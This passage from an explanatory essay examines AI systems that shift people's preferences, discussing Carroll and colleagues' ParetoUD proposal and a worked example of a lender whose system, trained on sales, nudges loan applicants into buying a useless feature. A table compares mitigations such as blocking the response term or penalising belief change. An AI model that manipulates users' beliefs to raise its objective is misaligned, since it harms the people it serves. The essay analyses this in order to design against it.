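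Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence only if every possible version of the person would prefer the system to no system at all. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making another worse off. For Bob, the only policy that passes is to leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a designer has to choose between being very cautious and making a moral judgement about which influence is acceptable. They assumed that the designer knows exactly how people's preferences change, so better data wouldn't remove the problem.

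Both halves of ParetoUD are necessary. The lender that openly requires applicants to spend $138 on the cosmetic feature passes the first half, because every version of an applicant who badly needs the loan would prefer this lender to none. It fails the second half, because she would be better off with a rule that let her put $100 into savings.

### Redesigning the lender

The table shows the effect of each change the lender could make, if made alone. It is based on the assumptions that applicants still misperceive the weights unless a better explanation corrects their mistake, and that training restarts from a savings weight of 0.8 where the method leaves the weight unchanged.

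| Change | Savings weight | What the applicant does | Sales | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | Spends $137 on the feature | $137 | No |
| Count only sales that informed applicants would make | 0.71 | Spends $87 on the feature | $87 | No |
| Drop the feature and the sales income | 1 | Saves $100 | $0 | Yes |
| Explain the rule and freeze the weights | 0.91 | Saves $110 | $0 | Yes |
| Explain the rule and keep training for sales | 0.71 | Spends $138 on the feature | $138 | Yes |
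| Block the response term | 0.8 | Spends $100 on the feature | $100 | No |
| Protect beliefs, frozen as they were at 0.8 | 0.8 | Spends $100 on the feature | $100 | No |
| Penalise change from $100 of purchases | 0.8 | Spends $100 on the feature | $100 | No |
| Penalise change from no purchases | 0.92 | Saves $139 | $0 | Yes |

Blocking the response term most clearly leaves the problem in place. The lender could truthfully say that it no longer trains its system on people's reactions, while applicants went on wasting $100 each. Protecting beliefs has the same result here because the weights affect sales only through what applicants believe. The better of the two penalties gets people to save, but they save $30 more than they need to because they still misjudge the weights.

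The lender should drop the feature, take the sales income out of its objective, and tell applicants how much they need to save. Ignoring the cost of supplying the feature, it would then earn $13 more per applicant than it does now if it makes $150 on the applicant's loan, but $77 less if it makes only $60. In the second case, somebody will probably have to force it to change. The lender should also stop its managers from choosing between retrained versions by revenue, and repeat the three-group trial on the new page.

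For the lender that already publishes everything, explaining the design better or protecting applicants' beliefs would change nothing. Its applicants buy the feature because the lender won't lend to them otherwise, and they will stop when it no longer counts towards the loan.
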